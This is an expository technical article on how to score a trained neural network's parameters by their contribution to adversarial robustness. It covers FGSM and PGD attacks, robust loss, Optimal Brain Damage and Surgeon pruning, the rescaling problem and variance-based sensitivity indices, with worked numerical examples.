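# Scoring the parameters of a trained neural network by their contribution to robustness

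## What a robustness score measures and what it assumes

A robustness score measures how much the stability of a trained neural network's output depends on one part of the network. Researchers use these scores to decide which parts they can delete, retrain or repair, and to find out where the network's resistance to manipulated inputs comes from.

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. It does so in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, usually adds constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, written θ. Training adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels on a set of examples. In image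 networks, many layers are convolutional, meaning that their weights are grouped into small blocks called kernels, or "filters" in many papers. Each kernel slides across the image and produces one output channel, a map of where a certain pattern occurs.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has a layer of 32 kernels, a layer of 64 kernels, and a fully connected layer of size 1,024, in which every output depends on every input. One could score a single weight, one of the 96 kernels, or a whole layer.

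### Attacks on the input

With ordinary training, this network labels 99.2% of the test digits correctly. After a small, calculated change to each image, it labels 6.4% correctly. The changed images are adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, within a fixed limit, to make the network make a mistake. The limit is usually the maximum change allowed to any one pixel, written ε. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the usual ε is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values.

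Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a unit's sum. Suppose a unit sums n inputs, with weights of average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then moves by εmn. With 1,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, it moves by 1, although no single input has changed noticeably.

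Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the same idea to a whole network:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. The method uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the most damaging change within the limit. For a deep network, it works better the closer the loss is to linear over that range. With ε at 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

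FGSM is built for speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that several smaller steps do better than one large one. The standard iterated attack is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step has size α and uses a newly computed gradient. The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region.

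Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because robust accuracy depends on it. For example, a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy is 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since an attack that fails does not prove that no adversarial example exists. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests its entries with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. In its CIFAR-10 table, a network with standard training has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy, Mądry and colleagues' entry has 87.14% and 44.04%, and the first-place entry, from 2024, has 93.68% and 73.71%. The second-place entry reaches 75.28%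 under AutoAttack, but a different attack lowers this to 73.10%.

Making a network robust also lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched 184 robust networks from this leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a related design. The robust networks' clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average, depending on the dataset and the attack limit. If robustness depends on only some parts of a network, retraining the others might recover some of that accuracy, which is one practical reason to score the parts.

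### Robust loss

Most scores rest on a loss and not on an accuracy. Accuracy moves in jumps, one input at a time, while a loss moves smoothly enough to have derivatives. The robust loss is the average loss when each input gives way to its worst allowed perturbation δ:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice researchers approximate it with PGD. Adversarial training is an attempt to make R(θ) small by attacking each batch of training examples, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large ε, networks trained with FGSM resist that one-step attack but have no resistance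 to PGD, so they trained with PGD instead.

To adjust the weights, Mądry and colleagues held each adversarial example fixed and took the gradient of the loss at that point. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum of the loss. They acknowledge that neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the robust loss still fell steadily.

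Robust loss can rise sharply while robust accuracy falls much less. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tracked both during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Late in training, the robust loss on test images rose to around 4, compared with about 2.3 for uniform guessing among ten classes, while the robust error rose much less. Most of the excess loss came from images the network already misclassified. A part of the network can therefore score high on robust loss because changing it makes wrong answers more confident, even if it causes hardly any new errors. The two quantities also need different attacks. AutoAttack stops once it finds an error and does not maximise the loss, so Stutz and colleagues used it to measure the error and PGD to measure the loss.

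### Stability to input changes and to weight changes

Everything so far concerns changes in the input, from x to x + δ, with the weights fixed. A network can also be stable or unstable when its weights change from θ to θ + Δ. This matters because hardware faults flip bits in memory and engineers round weights to save space. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) treats this separately and gives bounds for changes to one layer, to selected layers and to all layers.

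The parts of a network consist of weights, so a score for a part has to come from changing weights. Many scores therefore measure stability to weight changes in order to say something about stability to input changes, and the step from one to the other needs a justification. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that for a small input change there is a weight change with the same effect on the output:

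$$f(x+\delta;\theta) = f(x;\theta+\Delta)$$

For a single linear layer with weight matrix W this is easy to check. The weight change

$$\Delta = \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

gives (W + Δ)x = Wx + Wδ = W(x + δ), as required. But this Δ depends on x. Two images generally need two different weight changes, whereas a score applies one weight change to all images at once.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained small four-layer networks on MNIST and attacked their inputs and weights together, at varying strengths. The adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than the ordinary one, and a network trained to withstand weight changes did only slightly better than the ordinary one against input attacks. These results cover one architecture and one easy dataset, so they do not establish a general rule, but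 they are enough to show that neither kind of robustness can simply stand in for the other. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives a counterexample to a published guarantee that derived one from the other.

A partial remedy is to include the attack in what the score measures. Stutz and colleagues changed the weights, attacked the changed network, and recorded how much the robust loss had risen. A small rise means that the robust loss is "flat" around the trained weights. They found that flatter robust loss correlated with greater robustness across many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and they argue that one cannot expect the same of flatness in the clean loss. Because this evidence compares whole networks, it does not establish that, within one network, the layer with the steepest robust loss contributes most to robustness.

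### The general form of a score

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, apply the same subtraction to one layer at a time. For any part i, the general form is

$$s_i = R(\theta + \Delta_i) - R(\theta)$$

where Δ_i changes part i and is zero everywhere else. A large positive score means that the change does damage. A score near zero means that the robust loss hardly moves, and a negative one that the changed network is more robust than the original. Behind the number lie four choices: how to change the part, how far, what to measure, and against what baseline.

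Ablation removes the part, usually by setting it to zero, so that Δ_i = −θ_i. Other scores add random noise, search for the most damaging direction of change (as Zhu and colleagues do), or take a derivative as the change shrinks to zero. Ablation tests whether the network can do without the part, while a worst-case change measures how much harm altering it could do. A network might work well without a kernel and still be badly harmed by some change to it.

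The size of the change matters as much as its kind. It is often measured relative to the norm of a layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Stutz and colleagues could use changes as large as half of each layer's norm in random directions, but in the worst direction the robust loss rose quickly at 0.5% of the norm. Zhu and colleagues limited the change to 10% of the norm.

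The formula can use the clean loss, robust accuracy, or the gap between clean and robust accuracy in place of R. Choosing the quantity also means choosing the set of inputs and the attack, for the reasons given above.

The usual baseline is the unchanged network, and subtracting its loss keeps the score independent of how high that loss was to begin with. That baseline is less suitable when a method removes many weights at once. In *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023) combine parameter removal ("internal stress") with attacked inputs ("external stress"). They point out that a network with every weight at zero cannot match the original, so they vary the baseline with the amount of stress they apply.

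### Interaction

Scores taken one part at a time leave out what happens when two parts change together. The interaction of parts i and j is the effect of changing both, minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{ij} = \big[R(\theta+\Delta_i+\Delta_j) - R(\theta)\big] - s_i - s_j$$

In a hypothetical network, two kernels, A and B, have identical weights and so detect the same edge. The next layer uses whichever channel is stronger, so one copy is enough. The intact network has a robust loss of 0.5.

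| Kernels removed | Robust loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | – |
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 1 |

Both single scores are 0, and the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Anyone who deletes the kernels with the lowest scores will delete both and lose the edge detector. The kernels are redundant, meaning that one can do the work of the other, so their single scores don't reflect their importance as a pair.

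Interaction can also be negative. If two kernels form a chain, so that the second is useless without the first, removing either may add 1 to the loss and removing both may still add only 1. Their individual scores then sum to 2, twice the actual increase, and the interaction is −1.

Measuring every pair can still miss interactions among larger groups. With three copies of the edge detector, their single scores and pairwise interactions are all 0, because removing any two leaves one in place. The loss rises only when all three are removed. The 96 kernels of the small MNIST network form 4,560 pairs but 2⁹⁶ possible groups, so measuring every group is impossible.

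### Four assumptions to test

A researcher who ranks the parts of a network by score and acts on the ranking relies on some or all of the following assumptions.

- Parts act independently. If there are no interactions among the parts in a group, the cost of changing the whole group is the sum of the single scores.
- Small changes predict large ones. A derivative describes the loss in the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights. To remove a weight of 0.3 is to move it by 0.3, and a derivative predicts the result only if the loss keeps roughly the same slope, or a known curvature, along the way.
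- Scales are comparable. A change of 0.01 may be large for one layer and trivial for another, and it is possible to rescale the weights of many networks without altering their output. Limits set relative to each layer's norm, as in the work of Stutz and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues, are meant to deal with this.
- The attack stays fixed. Zhu and colleagues compute adversarial examples once, for the original network, and reuse them while the weights move, because searching for the worst weights and the worst inputs together takes much longer. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) describes the same practice as usual for measures of curvature. Stutz and colleagues attack each changed network afresh. For very small weight changes Danskin's theorem supports the cheaper method. For larger ones the old examples can only understate the true robust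 loss, since the worst perturbation of the changed network is at least as bad as the one left over from the original.

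## Scores from derivatives and curvature

Derivatives take less computation than any other score. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, which training already requires, whereas ablation needs a separate evaluation for each part. First derivatives are reliable only close to the trained weights. Second derivatives, which measure curvature, stay reliable a little further away and also capture some of the interaction between weights.

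### Functional sensitivity

Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026), in *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, work with the network's output and leave the loss aside. For a parameter θᵢ and an input x, the pointwise functional sensitivity is

$$S_i^*(x;\theta) = \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

If the output has m components, this is a list of m numbers. To get a single score, they take the root mean square over inputs and components:

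$$S_i(\theta) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|S_i^*(x;\theta)\|_2^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that raising the parameter by 0.01 moves the output by about 0.005 in this average sense. Computing the score doesn't require the correct labels. Squaring the derivative before averaging prevents cancellation when a parameter pushes the output up on some inputs and down on others. If the derivative is +2 on half the inputs and −2 on the rest, its plain average is 0, but S is 2.

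They ran experiments to find the parameters that encode a symmetry. They trained small networks to tell points in an inner disc from points in a surrounding ring, a task whose answer stays the same when the picture rotates. They trained some networks on the full circle and others on only a 90° wedge. They then used least squares to combine the sensitivities of all the parameters into two directions in weight space, one that should rotate the learned function and one that should make it more symmetric. They moved the weights along each direction, either recomputing it at every step or keeping the one computed at the start.

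The function changed much as predicted when the directions were recomputed, but a trained network could deviate far from the prediction when they were kept fixed. An untrained network with random weights deviated much less. A model of a particle moving in a rotationally symmetric force field behaved similarly to the trained networks. The fixed direction worked for the first few steps, and then the error built up.

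Scoring all the weights once and then changing many of them means following a fixed direction in this sense. The experiment used small networks and no adversarial inputs, so it doesn't show how far the weights of a large image classifier can be moved before the derivative becomes unreliable. It does suggest that tests on random, untrained weights are a poor way to judge how far a derivative can be trusted.

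### The gradient of the loss and parameter corruption

An older score uses the loss and looks for the worst change. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, take a group of weights w and measure how much the loss can rise when someone alters them by a limited amount:

$$\Delta_{\max} L = \max_{a \in S}\,\big[L(w+a) - L(w)\big]$$

The set S contains the allowed changes, which are limited in size by ε and alter at most n weights. For small ε, the loss rises by approximately the sum of aᵢgᵢ, where aᵢ is the change to weight i and gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. If ε limits each weight separately, this sum is largest when the n weights with the largest |gᵢ| each move by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of their |gᵢ|. This is the fast gradient sign method applied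 to the weights instead of the pixels.

Sun and colleagues compared this calculated corruption with random corruption of the same size. They tested ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The unaltered network's accuracy was 72.5%.

| Change to every weight (ε) | Accuracy after random change | Accuracy after gradient-based change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | within 0.1 points of 72.5% | 62.2% |
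| 0.001 | within 0.1 points of 72.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Moving only 100 well-chosen weights by 1 each also brought accuracy down to 0.1%, whereas moving 100 random weights by the same amount had no visible effect. This is because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With k dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√k. With a million weights that is 0.001, so the slope along a random direction is about a thousandth of the slope along the gradient. A network that tolerates random noise in its weights may therefore still have a few very steep directions.

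They then applied the method to one component at a time. Normalisation layers, which bring the numbers passing through a network into a standard range, were the most fragile. Convolutional layers were more fragile than fully connected ones. In ResNet-34, the early layers were more fragile than the late ones. In a Transformer trained to translate German into English, the embedding and attention layers were fairly robust. The upper layers were the most fragile part of its decoder, which produces the translation.

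That ranking needs some caution. When comparing component types, Sun and colleagues changed up to ten weights in each, by as much as 10 in ResNet-34 and 0.2 in the Transformer. A step of 10 is far too large for a first derivative to predict its effect reliably, and using the same step for every component is fair only if their weights have similar scales. They also measured the loss on clean inputs, so the ranking concerns damage to the weights, not attacks on the input.

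Another difficulty with any score based on the gradient of the loss is that training lowers the loss until its slope is close to zero. In a well-trained network, the first-order prediction is therefore small for every weight, including those the network needs.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Curvature offers a way round this. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), wanted to shrink a network that read handwritten digits, and they defined the saliency of a parameter as the change in the training loss when one deletes it. They considered it far too laborious to delete each of about 2,600 parameters in turn and measure the result. Instead they predicted the result from a Taylor expansion of the loss E around the trained weights:

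$$\Delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\Delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\Delta_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\Delta_i\Delta_j + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here Δᵢ is the change in weight i, and hᵢⱼ is a second derivative, the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. The values hᵢⱼ form a square table called the Hessian matrix, H, which had about 6.5 million entries for this network.

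Le Cun and colleagues simplified the expansion until they could compute it. They assumed that training had converged, which makes every gᵢ zero. They assumed that the loss is nearly quadratic, which removes the higher-order terms. And they ignored the cross terms, those with i ≠ j, which amounts to assuming that the weights do not interact. Deleting a weight of value wᵢ means setting Δᵢ = −wᵢ, so what remains is

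$$s_i^{\text{OBD}} = \frac{1}{2}\,h_{ii}\,w_i^2$$

Computing the diagonal entries hᵢᵢ takes about as much work as computing the gradient. A weight's size is an unreliable guide to its importance because the score also depends on curvature. A weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 scores 0.5, and a weight of 1 with curvature 0.01 scores 0.005, so deleting the smallest weights first would remove the more important one before the other.

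The test network had 2,578 free parameters and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting by size, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies matched the actual loss for up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to the ignored cross terms, which matter more as more parameters are deleted, and the higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted. By retraining after deletion, they could remove about 1,500 parameters with almost no loss of performance.

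Judging by the saliencies, the second-to-last layer of an earlier and larger version of the network was expendable. Removing it halved the number of parameters. The squared error, which is the loss that saliency predicts, became ten times larger on the training set and 50% larger on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Two weights are enough to show what the cross terms do. Let both have the value 1 and curvature 1, and let the cross term between them be c. For changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ the loss rises by

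$$\Delta E = \frac{1}{2}\Delta_1^2 + \frac{1}{2}\Delta_2^2 + c\,\Delta_1\Delta_2$$

Removing either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, which is its Optimal Brain Damage score. Removing both raises the loss by 1 + c, while the two scores add up to 1. The difference, c, is the interaction between the weights. If c is 0.9, the loss rises by 1.9, and if c is −0.9, it rises by only 0.1. For any quadratic loss at its minimum, the interaction between weights i and j is hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ.

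When c is 0.9, the loss depends mainly on the sum of the two weights, so increasing either one can offset most of the effect of removing the other. When c is −0.9, the loss depends mainly on their difference, which stays nearly the same if both weights are removed but changes if only one is.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms and let the remaining weights adjust. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the cheapest change Δ that sets weight q to zero:

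$$\min_{\Delta}\ \frac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_q = -w_q$$

The standard technique is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives HΔ = −λe, where e is the vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere, so Δ = −λH⁻¹e. The constraint then fixes λ at w_q divided by the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. Substituting this back gives the best adjustment and its cost:

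$$\Delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e, \qquad s_q^{\text{OBS}} = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

If H has no cross terms, the diagonal entry of its inverse is 1/h_qq and the score is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage. In the two-weight example, the entry is 1/(1 − c²), which is about 5.26 when c is 0.9 or −0.9, and the score is about 0.095 instead of 0.5. The surviving weight moves from 1 to 1.9 if c is 0.9, and to 0.1 if c is −0.9.

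| Cross term c | Remove one, no adjustment | Remove one, adjust the other | Then remove the other | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 1.805 | 1.9 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

Optimal Brain Surgeon scores for single weights do not distinguish the two cases either, because both weights score 0.095 whatever the sign of c. The difference appears only after one deletes a weight, updates the other and recomputes the scores, as Hassibi and Stork's procedure does after every deletion.

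In every problem Hassibi and Stork examined, the Hessian had many cross terms as large as its diagonal entries. In a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, deletion by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight. After either of the first two deletions, the network could no longer learn XOR, even with retraining, while Optimal Brain Surgeon kept the error at zero without retraining. When they repeated the test from other starting points, only Optimal Brain Surgeon selected the correct weight every time. On the MONK's problems, three small benchmarks in logical classification, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 at the same accuracy.

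They did not compute the second derivatives directly. When the network's outputs are close to the correct answers and the loss is squared error, the Hessian is approximately an average of products of first derivatives. For a network with one output f and P training examples,

$$H \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P} X_k X_k^{\top}, \qquad X_k = \frac{\partial f(x_k)}{\partial w}$$

The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ is then the mean squared derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ, which equals the square of the functional sensitivity Sᵢ over the training inputs. The Optimal Brain Damage score becomes ½(Sᵢwᵢ)². Sensitivity and saliency thus differ mainly in the size of the weight change they assume. Sᵢ gives the effect of changing each weight by the same small amount, while Sᵢ|wᵢ| estimates the effect of setting each weight to zero.

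The full Hessian of a modern network is impractically large. For a network with a million weights, it has 10¹² entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. Later methods therefore approximate it. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) lists several approximations, including one that treats each layer separately and K-FAC, which builds large blocks of the Hessian from products of much smaller matrices.

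### Curvature of the robust loss

Both brain-named scores use the clean training loss, and replacing it with the robust loss is less simple than it looks. Lee and colleagues point out that the gradient term no longer vanishes. Adversarially trained networks still make many mistakes under attack, so their weights do not sit at a minimum of the adversarial loss. For a single weight the prediction should then be

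$$s_i \approx -g_i w_i + \frac{1}{2}h_{ii}w_i^2$$

Suppose a weight of 1 has slope 0.2 and curvature 0.1. Its Optimal Brain Damage score is 0.05, which suggests the weight is slightly useful. But the full expression gives −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, so deleting the weight would lower the robust loss.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to find a better point to expand around. They multiply every weight by a mask between 0 and 1 and adjust all the masks m together to minimise the loss on attacked images. Near that point the slope should be small again, and they compute

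$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{2}\,[w\odot(1-m)]^{\top} H\,[w\odot(1-m)]$$

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. This is the predicted rise in the adversarial loss when one restores whatever the masks had taken away. It includes cross terms, at least within the blocks of H that they approximate, and so can treat several weights as a group. It does not answer quite the same question as deletion, since a weight whose mask stays at 1 contributes nothing to the sum however important it is. Lee and colleagues report that their method prunes adversarially trained networks without losing robustness, and that the parameters of the first layer are highly sensitive to adversarial examples.

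Danskin's theorem gives the slope of the robust loss but not its curvature. At the trained parameters, the loss on fixed adversarial examples has the same value and slope as the robust loss, and it is never higher than the robust loss elsewhere. If both losses have second derivatives at that point, the curvature on fixed examples is therefore either right or too low, so deleting a parameter may do more harm than its score predicts.

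### The rescaling problem

Most modern networks contain units whose nonlinear function is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Take one such unit with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, so that its contribution to the output is

$$f(x) = v\,\max(0, ux)$$

Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every x, because the unit's activation becomes ten times as large and the next layer weights it a tenth as much. But for positive u and x, the derivative with respect to u is vx, which becomes a tenth as large, and the derivative with respect to v is ux, which becomes ten times as large.

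| | u | v | Output at x = 1 | Sensitivity to u | Sensitivity to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Two weights that tied now differ by a factor of 100, although the function, its clean accuracy and its response to every attack are unchanged. The same holds for a unit with a bias if the bias is also multiplied by 10. As *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains, each hidden unit can be rescaled independently, so infinitely many weight settings give the same function.

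Rescaling also affects scores for whole units. One could rank units by how much their activation varies across inputs, on the theory that a nearly constant unit does little. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling units independently can put those with non-zero variance in any order under this score. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights cancels the scale and keeps the order stable. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) credits Dinh and colleagues (2017) with showing that rescaling also undermines measures of flatness based on the Hessian.

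Stutz and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues limit each change to a percentage of the layer's norm. This helps when a whole layer changes scale, but only partly when single units do, because scaling up one unit's incoming weights raises the layer's norm and so allows larger changes to every other unit in that layer.

### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to multiply each derivative by its weight. In the example, the products are 1 × 1 and 1 × 1 before rescaling, and 10 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 10 afterwards, so all four are 1. Rescaling also leaves Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon scores unchanged. Both use the squared weight, and when a weight grows tenfold, its curvature falls a hundredfold and its entry in the inverse Hessian rises a hundredfold, which offsets the change in the square.

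If the gradient gᵢ is of the loss rather than the output, weight times gradient also gives a first-order estimate of the change in loss from deleting a weight, −gᵢwᵢ. Like any linear estimate, it ignores curvature. For example, the loss ½(w − 1)² has zero gradient at its minimum, w = 1, so the estimated change is zero, but deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.5.

Another fix is to change the unit of measurement. Muriithi and colleagues divide the credit for a change in the function among many parameters. Plain least squares would make this division depend on the parameters' arbitrary scales, so they weight each parameter's step cᵢ by its sensitivity Sᵢ and minimise the sum of Sᵢ²cᵢ². Rescaling that multiplies cᵢ by some factor divides Sᵢ by the same factor, so their product does not change. This works for dividing up a given change, but it cannot fix a ranking by sensitivity itself, because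 dividing each Sᵢ by its own value gives every parameter a score of 1.

One can also leave single weights behind and work with paths. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, multiply the weights along every route from the input to the output. On the route through the example unit the product is uv, which is 1 both before and after rescaling. Writing Φ(θ) for the list of all such products, they prove that

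$$\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1 \le \max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\,\|\Phi(\theta)-\Phi(\theta')\|_1$$

as long as no weight changes sign between θ and θ′. Deleting weights satisfies this condition, and in that case two forward passes are enough to compute the distance on the right, even though the number of paths is astronomical. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, the path calculation took 15 milliseconds.

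The inequality puts an upper limit on how much a deletion can change the output. The actual change can be far smaller, because the distance ignores cancellation. If one unit contributes max(0, x) and another contributes −max(0, x), removing both leaves the output unchanged, but the distance is 2. The result covers networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections but not attention, so it does not apply to Transformers.

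A local score can be unreliable for large parameter changes even with the effect of scale removed. Optimal Brain Surgeon, for example, fails on the ReLU unit. Suppose u and v are both 1, the only training example has x = 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is ½(1 − uv)². All four entries of the Hessian are 1, so the quadratic model predicts that removing u and raising v from 1 to 2 leaves the loss at 0. But when u is 0, the unit outputs 0 whatever v is, so the loss is 0.5. Optimal Brain Damage makes a cruder assumption but happens to predict this loss correctly.

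This error comes from the rescaling direction. Scaling u up and v down to match leaves the function unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse. Hassibi and Stork knew that the Hessian is normally singular and added a small constant, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to its diagonal. Doing this here makes the Hessian invertible, but the score for u is then about equal to the constant.

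Rescaling is only one way to change a network's parameters without changing its function. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) warns that a measure unaffected by rescaling may still be affected by other such changes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists two more. One is swapping units within a layer, which is harmless for scoring because each unit keeps its score. The other is changing weights that don't affect the outputs on the data. For example, if a pixel is black (value 0) in every image, the weight attached to it can take any value.

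On clean images, that weight's sensitivity and Optimal Brain Damage score are both zero. But an attacker can brighten the pixel by ε, which changes the unit's sum by ε times the weight, so the attacker gains more when the unused weight is larger.

### Low weight sensitivity with high input sensitivity

The black pixel is an extreme case of a difference between sensitivity to a weight and sensitivity to an input, which also appears in a one-weight model. Let f = θx, with θ = 100 and x = 0.01, so the output is 1. The derivative is x = 0.01 with respect to the weight and θ = 100 with respect to the input. Raising the weight by 0.1 therefore raises the output by 0.001, while raising the input by 0.1 raises it by 10. With θ = 0.01 and x = 100, the output is still 1, but the two derivatives are swapped.

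Multiplying the derivative by the weight θ does not help here. The product is 1 in both versions of the model, but an attacker who can shift x by ε can move the output by 100ε in one and by 0.01ε in the other. A pixel attack is limited in absolute size, and no score computed only from clean outputs reflects that limit.

A derivative gives information about input robustness only if the quantity being differentiated includes the attack. In this model, the attacker's largest effect on the output is ε|θ|. Its derivative with respect to θ is ε, and deleting the weight removes the whole effect, which is 100ε in the first version. In a real network, the derivative of the robust loss gives the same kind of information, but its accuracy depends on how well the chosen attack approximates that loss.

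### Variance-based indices

Global sensitivity analysis is another way to address the locality of derivatives. It involves varying the parameters over a whole range and measuring how much each contributes to the variation in the result. Engineers use it to study computer simulations with uncertain settings. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol.

Let the inputs X₁, …, X_d be independent random variables and let f be the result. The first-order index of Xᵢ measures how much the average result changes with Xᵢ. The total index measures how much the result varies with Xᵢ when all the other inputs, written X₋ᵢ, are held at fixed values, averaged over those values:

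$$S_i^{\text{first}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_i^{\text{total}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid X_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The total index includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ, so it is never smaller than the first-order index. The two are equal only if Xᵢ does not interact with any other variable.

De Lozzo and Marrel (2014), in *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis*, give an example in which they differ sharply:

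$$f = h(X_1) + a\,h(X_1)\,h(X_2)$$

Here h(X₁) and h(X₂) each have mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of f is 1 + a², which is 5 when a = 2. The average of f is 0 for any fixed value of X₂ because h(X₁) averages to 0, so the first-order index of X₂ is 0. But X₂ controls how strongly X₁ affects f, and this interaction accounts for a² = 4 of the 5 units of variance, so the total index of X₂ is 0.8. X₁ has a first-order index of 0.2 and a total index of 1. The derivative with respect to X₂ is also 0 at any point where h(X₁) is 0.

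Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, illustrate the problem with a small probability model of a disease and two medical tests. The derivatives of the disease's probability with respect to the tests' probabilities of being positive are 0.015 and 0.060. Changing either test's probability alone has little effect, but raising both together steeply increases the probability of disease. They add that if a parameter's total index is small, one can safely fix it at any reasonable constant, which is close to what someone pruning a network wants to know.

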